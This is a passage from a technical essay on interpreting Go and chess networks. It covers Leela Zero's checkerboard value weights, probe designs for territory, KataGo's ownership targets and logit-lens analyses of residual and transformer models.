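|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
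| Add 2 to every square | 21 | 19 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Add 2 to the left half | 13 | 11 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Add 2 to one dark square | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Subtract 0.5 from every square, then apply ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 73% |

Adding the same amount to every square changes nothing. This is nearly true of any rectangular area too, since a rectangle has at most one more square of one colour than of the other. The full 19 by 19 board, for example, has 181 points of one colour and 180 of the other.

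The checkerboard might therefore help by letting the value share channels with features that vary smoothly over the board, such as a map of which areas each player controls. Later layers could recover the smooth feature by averaging neighbouring points, and the value by alternately adding and subtracting them. Du did not test this hypothesis.

The last two rows of the table show its limits. A feature that is high at a single point, such as a stone or a good move, does not cancel out and would disturb the value. Smooth features can also disturb it if they push part of the value board below zero, where the ReLU removes the difference between the colours.

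Networks can learn to share space in this way. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) examines a network that turns aerial photographs into maps and back. The maps looked ordinary, but they contained a faint, rapidly varying signal that encoded details of the photographs not otherwise shown in the maps. However, CycleGAN's training directly rewarded it for fitting both kinds of information into one image. Leela Zero has 256 channels, so the pressure to share them may be much weaker. One could test the hypothesis by splitting each trunk channel into a smooth part and an alternating part, and checking whether the two vary independently from position to position.

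### Known causes of checkerboards

Checkerboard patterns are a familiar problem in networks that generate images. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced them mainly to deconvolution, an operation that enlarges an image by having each point contribute to a small square of points in the larger one. If the squares are three points wide but only two points apart, they overlap unevenly. Some points then get twice as many contributions as others along a line, and four times as many in two dimensions.

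Strided convolutions, which skip points to shrink an image, have a similar effect on gradients, which show how the output depends on each input. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image and a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 elsewhere. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, each pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by all four weights in turn, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

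*Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) lists the same two causes: layers that enlarge an image affect the output, and layers that shrink it affect the gradients. Odena and colleagues also saw a less regular pattern, which they attributed to max pooling.

Leela Zero has no deconvolution, strides or pooling, so Du considered its checkerboards a new phenomenon. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published explanation of them. Still, the earlier work doesn't imply that such patterns need an uneven layer. Odena and colleagues found that deconvolutions with perfectly even overlap often learned filters that caused similar patterns. When they trained an image generator against a second network that judged its images, very mild patterns remained even when the second network began with an ordinary convolution.

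Leela Zero's value head has learned weights that use the checkerboard pattern, which is usually unwanted noise in image networks.

### How ordinary convolutions could make one

The value head's dense layer has no information about which points are neighbours, so any fixed arrangement of plus and minus signs would work equally well. The regular pattern therefore probably comes from the convolutions in the trunk.

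Convolutions do have a special relationship with checkerboards. Let $s(p)$ be the checkerboard of 1 and −1 again, and $k(\delta)$ a filter's weight for the neighbour at offset $\delta$. Since $s(p+\delta) = s(p)\,s(\delta)$ if $s$ is 1 at offset zero,

$$\sum_\delta k(\delta)\,s(p+\delta) = s(p)\sum_\delta k(\delta)\,s(\delta)$$

Away from the edges, every filter turns a checkerboard into a scaled copy of the same checkerboard. Apart from reversing all the signs, only three other arrangements of 1 and −1 behave this way for every filter: a uniform board, alternating rows and alternating columns. These patterns can keep their shape through many convolutions, which would make them convenient for storing a number that doesn't belong to any particular point. A uniform board would mix most easily with smooth features, but this doesn't explain why the network would use a checkerboard rather than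 stripes.

A checkerboard also needs a starting point, because a convolution without edges treats all points of a uniform board alike. Zero padding can provide that starting point. In the experiments of Islam and colleagues, removing the padding hurt accuracy most near the border. *Mind the Pad* (2020) plotted an image network's activations for a blank input and found lines along the borders. In later layers the lines became thicker and more numerous, and they differed on each side because the filters were asymmetric.

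It takes only a simple filter to turn padding into stripes. Start with a board of zeros and repeatedly replace each number by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x(p{\uparrow})\big)$$

where $p{\uparrow}$ is the point above $p$ and the padding is always 0. After $n$ steps, the top $n$ rows alternate between 1 and 0, so 19 steps fill the board. The same procedure from the left edge gives alternating columns. If $r$ is the row pattern and $c$ the column pattern, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c-r)$ is a checkerboard. Leela Zero's 81 convolutions leave plenty of room for this. Whether training found this route or another one is unknown.

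Other heads may not lead to the same pattern. KataGo's 2020 design predicts the winner from channel means. A checkerboard of 1 and −1 on a 19 by 19 board averages only 1/361 or −1/361, so KataGo has to store the value in some other form. In the convolutional networks of Leela Chess Zero, each value feature has 32 maps instead of one. With the current output format, each feature also has separate weights for win, draw and loss, so it no longer has a single sign.

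### What the trunk has to compute

The weights show where the value head gets its information, but not how the trunk computes who is winning. They also don't show that the network counts territory, and Du did not check whether it does.

Checkerboard weights rule out the simplest way of counting a player's area. Suppose one trunk channel held 1 at every point owned by the player to move and 0 elsewhere. A head with equal weights everywhere could add these up to get that player's area. With checkerboard weights, most of the sum would cancel, and a solid area of 100 points might contribute no more than a single point would.

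The trunk could instead finish the calculation itself and write the result across the board as a checkerboard. But there is a second possibility, in which the head still does the counting. Call the 181 points that share the corners' colour dark and the other 180 light. Suppose that $g$ is 1 at the dark points that the player owns and at the light points that the opponent owns, and 0 everywhere else. If every point has an owner,

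$$\sum_{\text{dark}} g - \sum_{\text{light}} g = n_{\text{dark}} - (180 - n_{\text{light}}) = n - 180$$

where $n$ is the number of points that the player owns. The difference between the colours then gives the exact area.

On the value board of a finished game, the same colour of squares should be brighter everywhere if the trunk writes out a final result. If the head counts instead, the brighter colour should change at every border between the players' areas.

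Komi provides another way to examine this because it has no location. If the player to move owns 182 points, they lose as Black but win as White. Swapping the two colour grids in the input, without moving any stones, should therefore change the predicted winner. The difference between the two value boards would show how the network represents information about the whole board.

Other researchers have tried to explain the value from the stones instead of the weights. *Explaining AlphaGo* trained small networks that each take only part of the board as input, such as one of nine overlapping 10 by 10 areas, and another network that sets how much each part counts. This divides the predicted result between regions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's value down into the effects of combinations of stones. There are $2^n$ combinations of $n$ stones, but in the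 experiments, only a small share of them mattered. Most of those involved many stones, which makes them hard to translate into concepts that a Go player would recognise.

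## Training probes for territory and other parts of the evaluation

Leela Zero has no output for who will own a given point, so neither head can show whether the trunk computes ownership as a step towards the value. One can train a probe to look for it, or for any other quantity that has no output. This involves collecting the activations in many positions, labeling each position with the quantity, and fitting the probe to predict the labels from the activations.

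### The linear probe

Write $x^{(l)}(p)$ for the 256 numbers that Leela Zero holds at point $p$ after block $l$. The simplest probe for ownership is

$$\hat q_l(p) = \sigma\big(w_l \cdot x^{(l)}(p) + b_l\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\hat q_l(p)$ is the estimated probability that the player to move will own $p$ at the end of the game. Fitting means choosing the 256 weights $w_l$ and the bias $b_l$ that give the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled positions. The network itself stays fixed, and all 361 points share the same weights. For a quantity that can take any value, such as the score, one leaves out $\sigma$ and minimises the squared error instead.

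*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a probe looks for a hyperplane, a flat surface that separates the activations of inputs with a feature from those of inputs without it. A more flexible probe might predict better, but it could be computing part of the answer itself. For example, a large enough probe could learn to judge territory from activations that encode only the positions of the stones.

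A probe for a quantity that belongs to the whole board needs every point as input, which takes 361 × 256 = 92,416 weights in Leela Zero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 inputs per layer and added a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. They point out that the penalty can make a probe miss information that the network has. For example, a channel might mark the square of the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. The probe needs a separate weight for each square, and the penalty can remove the weights for squares where this rarely happens. Sharing weights between points avoids this problem for ownership.

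Two of Du's findings in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* complicate the search in Leela Zero. Some channels hold their contents one row away from where they belong, so the probe for a point should also see the eight points around it. That makes 9 × 256 = 2,304 inputs. The value head also reads the board in a checkerboard pattern, so ownership might change sign from one point to the next. Averaged over the board, such a channel has almost no correlation with ownership, and a probe with shared weights would miss it. A second set of weights solves this:

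$$z_l(p) = w_l \cdot x^{(l)}(p) + b_l + s(p)\,\big(w'_l \cdot x^{(l)}(p) + b'_l\big)$$

Here $s(p)$ is 1 on dark points and −1 on light ones, and $\hat q_l(p) = \sigma(z_l(p))$. Suppose a channel marks the player's dark points and the opponent's light points, as in the earlier counting example. Then a weight of 2 in $w'_l$ and a bias $b'_l$ of −1 give exactly 1 for the player's points and −1 for the opponent's.

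### Labels, splits and controls

Labeling each point with its owner at the end of the game captures only one possible ending, and an unsettled area could have gone either way. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, obtained finer labels from Leela Zero by playing each position out 200 times, with 20 search steps per move, and averaging the results under Tromp-Taylor scoring. On a scale from −1 to 1, an average of 200 independent endings has a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07.

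All positions from one game share the same ending, so training and test positions should come from different games. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognising the game. McGrath and colleagues split their data by position instead. This probably did little harm, because they drew 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, about one per game, and their labels describe the position itself rather than how the game ended.

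The next step is to fit a separate probe at each layer, with the same settings, and compare each one with three controls. The first control is a probe on the raw board. No layer can contain more information about the position than the input does, so a probe measures how easy the information is to extract. If the raw-board probe does just as well, the network's computation has not made the quantity any easier to extract.

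The second control is an untrained network of the same design. Even random convolutions combine neighbouring points in thousands of ways, some of which happen to be useful to a probe. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this control for a network trained on Othello games. Probes recovered the board from the trained network but not from a randomly initialised one.

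The third control keeps the activations but shuffles the labels. A probe with 92,416 weights can fit many training sets by chance. Its accuracy on shuffled labels in new games shows whether the test is sound. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as labels for a similar purpose.

Ownership predictions should also be compared with a simpler baseline, because most stones stay on the board. In a position with 200 stones, 190 of which survive, copying each stone's colour and guessing at the 161 empty points gets about 75% of the board right. Cerioli and colleagues therefore compared ownership maps only at empty points. Stones that the opponent will later capture are another good test, since copying their colour gives the wrong answer.

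### What a good score shows

Even a probe that beats all these controls does not show that the network uses the information. Each block can add its result without removing what earlier blocks wrote, so a quantity may still be readable at the last layer, many blocks after the network last used it.

The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with the label. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a concept from such a confounder. Changing one concept on the board without changing another is also hard. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

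A low score is just as ambiguous, because the network may lack the information or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't separate. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) adds that linear probes measure how accessible a feature is but do not disentangle overlapping features. A useful follow-up is to erase the directions the probe found and fit a new probe. When *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) did this for the contents of Othello squares, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes, so there was no second linear copy of this information.

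### KataGo's ownership and score targets

For KataGo, Wu made ownership an explicit training target. The loss adds up the error at every point:

$$L_{\text{own}} = -\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_p \sum_a o(p,a)\,\log \hat o(p,a)$$

Here $b$ is the board's width, $a$ runs over the two players, and $\hat o$ is the prediction. The target $o(p,a)$ is 1 if player $a$ owns point $p$ at the end of the game, 0 if the other player does, and 0.5 if they share it. Dividing by $b^2$ turns the sum into an average, so ownership as a whole has the same weight, 1.5, as the prediction of the winner.

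KataGo also predicts a probability for each possible final score difference. Two terms train this prediction, each with a weight of 0.02:

$$L_{\text{score}} = -0.02\sum_x p_s(x)\log \hat p_s(x) + 0.02\sum_x\Big(\sum_{y<x}\big(p_s(y)-\hat p_s(y)\big)\Big)^2$$

The first term rewards only the probability on the exact score, while the second also depends on how far the predicted scores are from it. If the true difference is 5 points and possible scores are one point apart, the squared sum is 1 when the network puts all its probability on 6 and 15 when it puts it all on 20.

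Wu attributes the benefit of these targets to better credit assignment. Suppose that a player loses because the network misjudged one corner. The final result is a single bit, so it doesn't identify which part of the board caused the error. The ownership loss does, because its gradient at each point is proportional to $\hat o(p) - o(p)$. A point where the network gave 90% to the wrong player therefore produces a gradient 18 times as large as a point where it gave 95% to the right one.

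To measure the benefit, Wu trained a version without the ownership and score targets for about two days. It reached 1139 Elo, compared with 1329 for the main run after the same amount of self-play computation. With that gap, the stronger network would win about 75% of games. The version without the targets needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach a given strength, the largest factor among the six components Wu removed. The benefit lasted until the end of these runs, when the networks were about as strong as human professionals. Wu removed both targets together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

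KataGo's head predicts ownership with a 1x1 convolution followed by tanh, which has the same form as a linear probe with shared weights. But Wu trained this convolution together with the trunk, so its success does not show that a network would develop a map of ownership on its own.

The head's design also gives the prediction of the winner easy access to this map. Both start from the same channels $V_c(p)$ in the value head. If $m_c$ are the ownership weights, the average ownership score before the tanh is

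$$\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_p\sum_c m_c V_c(p) = \sum_c m_c\,\mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of channel $c$. The part that predicts the winner receives exactly these means, so a single weighted sum could give it a rough balance of territory. Comparing its weights with $m_c$ would show whether any of its features do this.

Ownership maps are forecasts of how play will continue. *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, a post by Wu under the name lightvector, shows maps from an early 15-block version of KataGo. Near a lone Black stone in a corner, one point was more likely to end up White's, because the network expected White to approach there. The map for an almost empty board also slightly favoured Black, who moves first.

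Adding up such a map gives only a rough score because, as Wu explained in the thread, training for each point separately does not make the errors cancel. If every point is off by 0.02 in the same direction, the total is off by 7 points, nearly as much as komi. Independent errors of 0.1 per point would typically add up to only about 2.

### Territory without a territory target

Wu's earlier GoNN experiments suggest that a map of territory can develop without any such target. In these experiments, which preceded KataGo, networks learned to predict the next move in human games from data that included neither the winner nor the score. In late 2017, Wu added global pooling to the policy head of one network and plotted the 16 channels that fed it. One channel was active in regions that the player to move controlled, and another in regions that the opponent controlled. A later version had a channel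 that looked like a rough map of territory and correctly marked a doomed White group as Black's area.

Strong players rarely play inside settled territory, so recognising it should help a network predict their moves. Wu thought the pooled channels might also help the network choose between safe and risky moves, depending on who was ahead. This evidence consists of a few pictures, and Wu did not measure how well the channels matched final ownership. Both networks also had pooling, which Leela Zero lacks.

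Du did not test Leela Zero for territory. In a comment on Du's post, Wu said the network almost certainly calculates something like it, though perhaps adjusted for certainty and with special fixes for different sources of uncertainty. With the certainty adjustment, ten points that each have a 60% chance of becoming Black's would count as a lead of two points rather than ten. This is an expert's opinion based partly on GoNN, and nobody seems to have tested it on Leela Zero's activations.

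### Concepts in AlphaZero's chess network

The most extensive probe study of a network of this type is about chess. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's 20-block chess network at many stages of a training run of one million steps. A concept, for them, is any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, layer and training stage, they fitted a sparse linear probe and measured it on 30,000 new positions by

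$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's value in position $m$, $\hat c_m$ the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the data and rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

Probes for Stockfish's total score did poorly until about 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. But probe accuracy for several concepts about pawns never rose far above zero, possibly because the sparse probe couldn't cover enough squares.

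Different concepts are clearest at different layers. Probe accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the network. For Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply in well-trained networks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that later layers either use up this information or store it in a less linear form. Someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly infer that the network never computed it.

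The probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's total score included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all of them, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search resolves such exchanges before it relies on the evaluation function, while AlphaZero's network often has to evaluate a position halfway through one.

In a separate experiment, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction and predicted the value head's output from the concepts:

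$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 steps, the weights came close to the piece values that chess books teach. They then used six broader Stockfish concepts, each scaled to the same spread. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter at about 32,000. Space appeared late and had a low weight, and imbalance had almost no weight.

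This regression uses the network's value output but none of its internal activations. It shows which human concepts the value follows across typical positions, but a concept's regression weight can also reflect something else correlated with that concept. The comparable experiment for Go would predict Leela Zero's value from the balance of territory.

### Go terms from annotated games

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed two Go networks with labels taken from human commentary. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated for weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments. For each position, the probe predicted which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment. They also created a second set of labels for four patterns, including walls and ladders, by applying rules to the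 board position.

One network learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play. Tomlin and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to the raw board and to every layer, using ten-fold cross-validation, and reported the best layer's ROC AUC. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random position with the term above a random one without it, so 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance.

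| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| point | a location, or the score | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| opponents | control word | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The board patterns were much easier to predict than the terms in comments, with averages of 0.96 and 0.98 against 0.68 and 0.70. The labels taken from comments are noisy because reviewers often leave out obvious things or discuss things that never happened in the game. The probes predicted the board patterns best from early layers and the terms best from later ones.

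A high score for one word is not enough to show that the network represents a Go concept. The probes predicted the non-technical control word "opponents" better than most of the Go terms, probably because it tends to appear in certain situations. As a group, however, the Go terms were clearly easier to predict than 60 control words, and the probes did better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained one.

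None of this settles the question of territory, since the closest word in the table, "point", has two meanings and low scores. As of October 2026, there seem to be no probe studies of Go networks from 2025 or 2026, and recent probing work on board games is mostly about chess and Othello. For example, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches the chess network for concepts that humans don't already have and so can't label.

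### A test for ownership in Leela Zero

One could test Wu's opinion directly by having Leela Zero play 5,000 varied games against itself, without resigning, until the owner of every point is clear. Ten positions from each game, seen from the side of the player to move, would give 50,000 positions and about 18 million labelled points. One would keep a fifth of the games for testing and fit the probe with neighbours and checkerboard weights, which has 4,610 parameters, to the output of the initial convolution and of each of the 40 blocks.

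Averaged playouts take too much compute to run on this many positions. With 150 moves left, 200 playouts at 20 search steps per move require up to 600,000 network evaluations for a single position. Running them on a hundred test positions is feasible and would show how well the probe works in unsettled areas.

KataGo's ownership output is an easier label to obtain, but it is KataGo's own estimate. Cerioli and colleagues compared it with Leela Zero's averaged playouts in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. At empty points, the correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and was higher later in the game. If a probe fitted to KataGo's labels reached a correlation of 0.8, the remaining error could come from differences between the two programs' estimates.

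The raw-board control should cover as much of the board as the layer does. After three blocks, the layer's output at a point can depend on input up to seven points away, so the control needs a 15 by 15 window from each of the 18 input grids, or 4,050 numbers. The untrained network covers the same area automatically.

| Accuracy at empty points and doomed stones | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No better than the controls at any layer | The trunk has no linear map of ownership, though it could have a non-linear one |
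| Rises and stays high to the last block | A map is available to the heads, so the value head could do the counting |
| Rises, then falls before the last block | The trunk probably turns the map into a total, or stores it in a less linear form |
| High only with the checkerboard weights | The map changes sign between neighbouring points, as it would if the value head counts |

Leela Zero's checkerboard weights are consistent with two ways of producing the value, and the last two results would help to decide between them. For the last result, one should also fit a probe to the value board alone, since the value head gets nothing else from the trunk.

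If the probe succeeds, its output can also test the idea of certainty-adjusted territory. The expected lead of the player to move is

$$D = \sum_p \big(2\hat q(p) - 1\big) + k$$

where $k$ is −7.5 for Black and 7.5 for White. One then fits $v \approx \tanh(\kappa D + e)$ separately for different stages of the game, because the same lead is safer near the end. Repeating the fit with every $\hat q(p)$ rounded to 0 or 1 gives a version that ignores certainty. If the unrounded lead predicts the value clearly better, that supports Wu's view. If neither predicts it well even in nearly finished games, Leela Zero's value depends on something else or the probe is missing part of the map.

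### A test for the top row

The second test concerns the pass move. Du showed that the head gives large weights to the top row of one channel, but did not show when this row receives its information. The test is to train a probe to predict the pass logit from the activations of the top row alone (19 × 256 = 4,864 numbers), and to compare it with probes trained on 19 points elsewhere. Good comparisons are the other three edges, each of the inner rows, and random sets of 19 points. Every probe has the same number of weights, penalty and training games.

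Passing becomes more likely as the board fills up, and almost any row can show how full the board is. A high $r^2$ could therefore mean only that the probe detects the stage of the game. To rule this out, the test should use late positions, include a baseline that uses only the move number, and shuffle labels only among positions with the same move number.

It should also present every position in all eight orientations and record the pass logit for each. The same stones then appear equally often at all four edges, so any difference between the edges comes from the network. All eight versions of a position have to go in the same set of games, either training or test.

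After the last block, the top row should do clearly better than the other sets, because the head reads it directly. The third row from the bottom might have a small advantage over the remaining rows, since Du found weights there too, though weaker than those in the top row. If another edge does best, someone has probably drawn the arrays in a different orientation. If all sets do about equally well, the pass information is probably spread across the board, and only the weights show which copy the head uses.

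The earlier blocks are more interesting. Information from the bottom of the board cannot reach the top row during the first eight blocks, whereas the middle row can draw on every other row after four. Only comparisons between edges are therefore fair in those first eight blocks. If all rows do equally well up to block 30 and the top row then pulls ahead, the trunk probably worked out elsewhere whether to pass and moved the result to the edge late. A lead that starts around block 10 and grows slowly would suggest that the edge collects the information gradually.

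## Applying the policy head to earlier layers

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labels or training, because it uses the network's already trained policy head. Applying it after each block shows how the ranking of moves changes through the network. It finds only information already in the form the head uses at the end of the trunk.

### Why a late head can read early layers

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du folds the ReLU at the end of each Leela Zero block into the block's correction $f_l$:

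$$\tilde f_l(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x + f_l(x)\big) - x$$

Wherever the ReLU changes nothing, $\tilde f_l$ equals $f_l$. The output of the last block is then a plain sum, and the logit lens leaves out the second part of it:

$$x^{(40)} = x^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l}^{39} \tilde f_j\big(x^{(j)}\big), \qquad \ell^{(l)} = \mathrm{Policy}\big(x^{(l)}\big)$$

The head begins with a weighted sum over channels, so any block can raise a move's score directly by adding to the right channels at the right point on the board. But early blocks may instead compute facts that only later blocks use, and the lens will then show noise or nothing. Whether the lens works therefore depends on what the network learned in training.

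Applying the policy head to earlier layers works reasonably well in Leela Zero. Du applied the policy head after every block and could recognise the shape of the board from the first block on. By layer 10, the brightest points were more or less the most probable moves in the final policy. (Du counts from 0, so this is the output of the eleventh of 40 blocks.) But the output remained noisy and did not resemble the final policy until after layer 30.

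Du measured this similarity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over 50 random boards from real games. For the final policy $P$ and a lens output $Q$, one can write it as

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_m P(m)\,\ln\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. It can be large even if both policies favour the same moves. Suppose the final policy puts all its probability on three moves, and the lens gives these moves the right proportions but only a share $r$ of the total, with the rest scattered over the board. The divergence is then exactly $\ln(1/r)$, which is 0.9 for a share of 40% and 3.0 for a share of 5%. So the 20 blocks between layers 10 and 30 may do little more than remove noise around moves that already stand out. To find out, one could check how often the final top move is already on top at each layer.

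The lens could also show after which block the pass score reaches the top row of $h_0$, because we can compute this row's contribution to the pass logit after every block without any training.

### Channel 166 from the first block to the last

Channel 166, which has the largest positive weight for $h_1$ in the policy head, resembles the policy throughout the trunk. After the first block it is active only at empty points, and later blocks refine it into a map of the best moves. One can therefore read it as a rough version of the policy at each block without applying the head.

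To compare the channel with the final policy, Du treated its activations as logits. Logits have a scale: tripling all of them turns a 2.7-fold difference in probability into a 20-fold one. The channel's scale need not be the right one, so Du fitted one factor $\lambda_l$ per layer:

$$Q_l(p) = \frac{e^{\lambda_l x^{(l)}_{166}(p)}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\lambda_l x^{(l)}_{166}(p')}}$$

and chose the $\lambda_l$ with the lowest KL divergence over the 50 boards. As a control, Du did the same for the average of all channels, to show that a well-chosen factor is not enough to produce a low divergence.

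A factor of zero gives every point the same probability, so the fitted divergence can't be worse than that of a uniform guess. A positive factor can't change the order of the moves, so it corrects only how confident the channel appears to be.

Some other channels hold the positions of one player's stones through the whole network, and most keep the same role for many blocks. Du concludes that the residual structure gives the network a preferred basis. Information about a point mostly stays at that point, except in the channels shifted by one row, and information in a channel mostly stays in that channel.

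The ReLU between blocks probably contributes to this. Without it, one could apply any rotation to the 256 channels, undo it in the weights applied to them, and get the same output, so no single channel would be special. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, so such a rotation would change the output.

Channels usually keep the same role from block to block, so a head trained on the last block can read the others, and researchers can follow a feature by plotting one channel. But Du found that a channel sometimes changes its role partway through the trunk. A block can clear it by adding large negative numbers, which the ReLU turns into zeros, and later blocks can use it for something else. The lens applies the same weight to the channel before and after the change. If a channel marks illegal moves at the end but held something unrelated at layer 10, the lens will wrongly lower the scores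 of whatever it marked there.

### Plans in the channels of a Sokoban network

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in 2025 is a clearer case of persistent channels. It has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. Of these 96 channels, 20 describe the future path of a box and 10 the future path of the player. Each of these 30 channels stands for one direction. If a box channel for "right" is high at a square, a box that reaches that square will move right from it. Another 29 channels combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call all 59 "path channels" because together they hold the plan.

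They tested this by setting a channel's previous value to zero at each step and letting the network recompute it from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

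Some path channels are short-term and predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels hold later moves. This lets the network store conflicting plans for one square. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second box's direction stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then appears in a short-term one.

Earlier studies of this network used linear probes to find the plan. Reading the channels directly was simpler and more accurately identified what causes the network's actions. Changing the box channels made the network choose a different action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for changes along the direction found by a probe. For the player's path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes' use of channels that only correlate with the plan.

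Since the channels keep their meaning, the weights between them also have a clear interpretation. Many filters copy a planned move to the next square in the same direction, so that paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, but multiplying these filters by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level. Other weights let the channels for different directions suppress each other. On a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

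The Sokoban network applies the same three layers repeatedly, so if a channel changed its meaning between two passes, the weights that read it would no longer process it correctly. Each of Leela Zero's 40 blocks has its own weights and could in principle use the channels differently. Stable channel meanings are therefore more surprising in Leela Zero than in the Sokoban network, and occasional changes of role are less surprising.

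### Repairing the lens for chess transformers

In August 2025, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek published *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which extended the logit lens to a transformer from Leela Chess Zero. Its main claim was that playing strength rises steadily through the layers while the preferences among moves change erratically. The current version, titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, makes the stronger claim that the network often works out the right move and then overrides it in its last layers. The figures below come from this version.

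The network has 15 layers, numbered from 0 to 14, and holds 768 numbers for each square. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each square separately. After each of them comes a layer normalisation:

$$h' = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)\big), \qquad h^{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h' + \mathrm{FF}(h')\big)$$

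$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a square's 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each hold 768 learned numbers, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The constant $\alpha$ is about 2.34.

In a transformer that normalises only the input of each sublayer, normalisation leaves the running sum unchanged, and the simple lens works as it does in a residual network. Here, every normalisation rescales the sum. After layer 10, a vector still has four layers, and so eight normalisations, ahead of it. Suppose one of its numbers is multiplied by a $\gamma$ of 1.2 each time and another by a $\gamma$ of 0.8. By the end, their ratio has changed by a factor of $1.5^8$, or about 26. Applying the policy head straight after layer 10 skips this rescaling, so the head receives the two numbers in badly wrong proportions.

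The repair keeps the rescaling and removes everything else. Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward sublayers to zero and drop the biases $\beta$. What remains of each normalisation is

$$N_j(h) = \gamma_j \odot \frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ recomputed for the new vector. The factor $\alpha$ has no effect, since the next division by $\sigma$ cancels it. The scores after layer $k$ are then

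$$\ell^{(k)} = \mathrm{Policy}\big(N_{30}(\cdots N_{2k+3}(h^{(k)})\cdots)\big)$$

for all 64 squares at once. Dropping the biases is a judgement call, but it matters little: keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

### Strength rises while moves come and go

Comparing each layer with the final output, as Du did, can't show whether an early policy is worse or merely different. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had the policies at the input and after each layer play chess against one another. Each pair played 200 openings twice, swapping colours, and each policy always chose its top move. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings and the probability of the correct move in two puzzles.

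| Policy read after | Elo | Solved puzzle: knight sacrifice | Lost puzzle: queen takes on f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 0.1% | 45.7% |
| Layer 6 | 997 | 26.7% | 47.9% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 25.4% | 59.3% |
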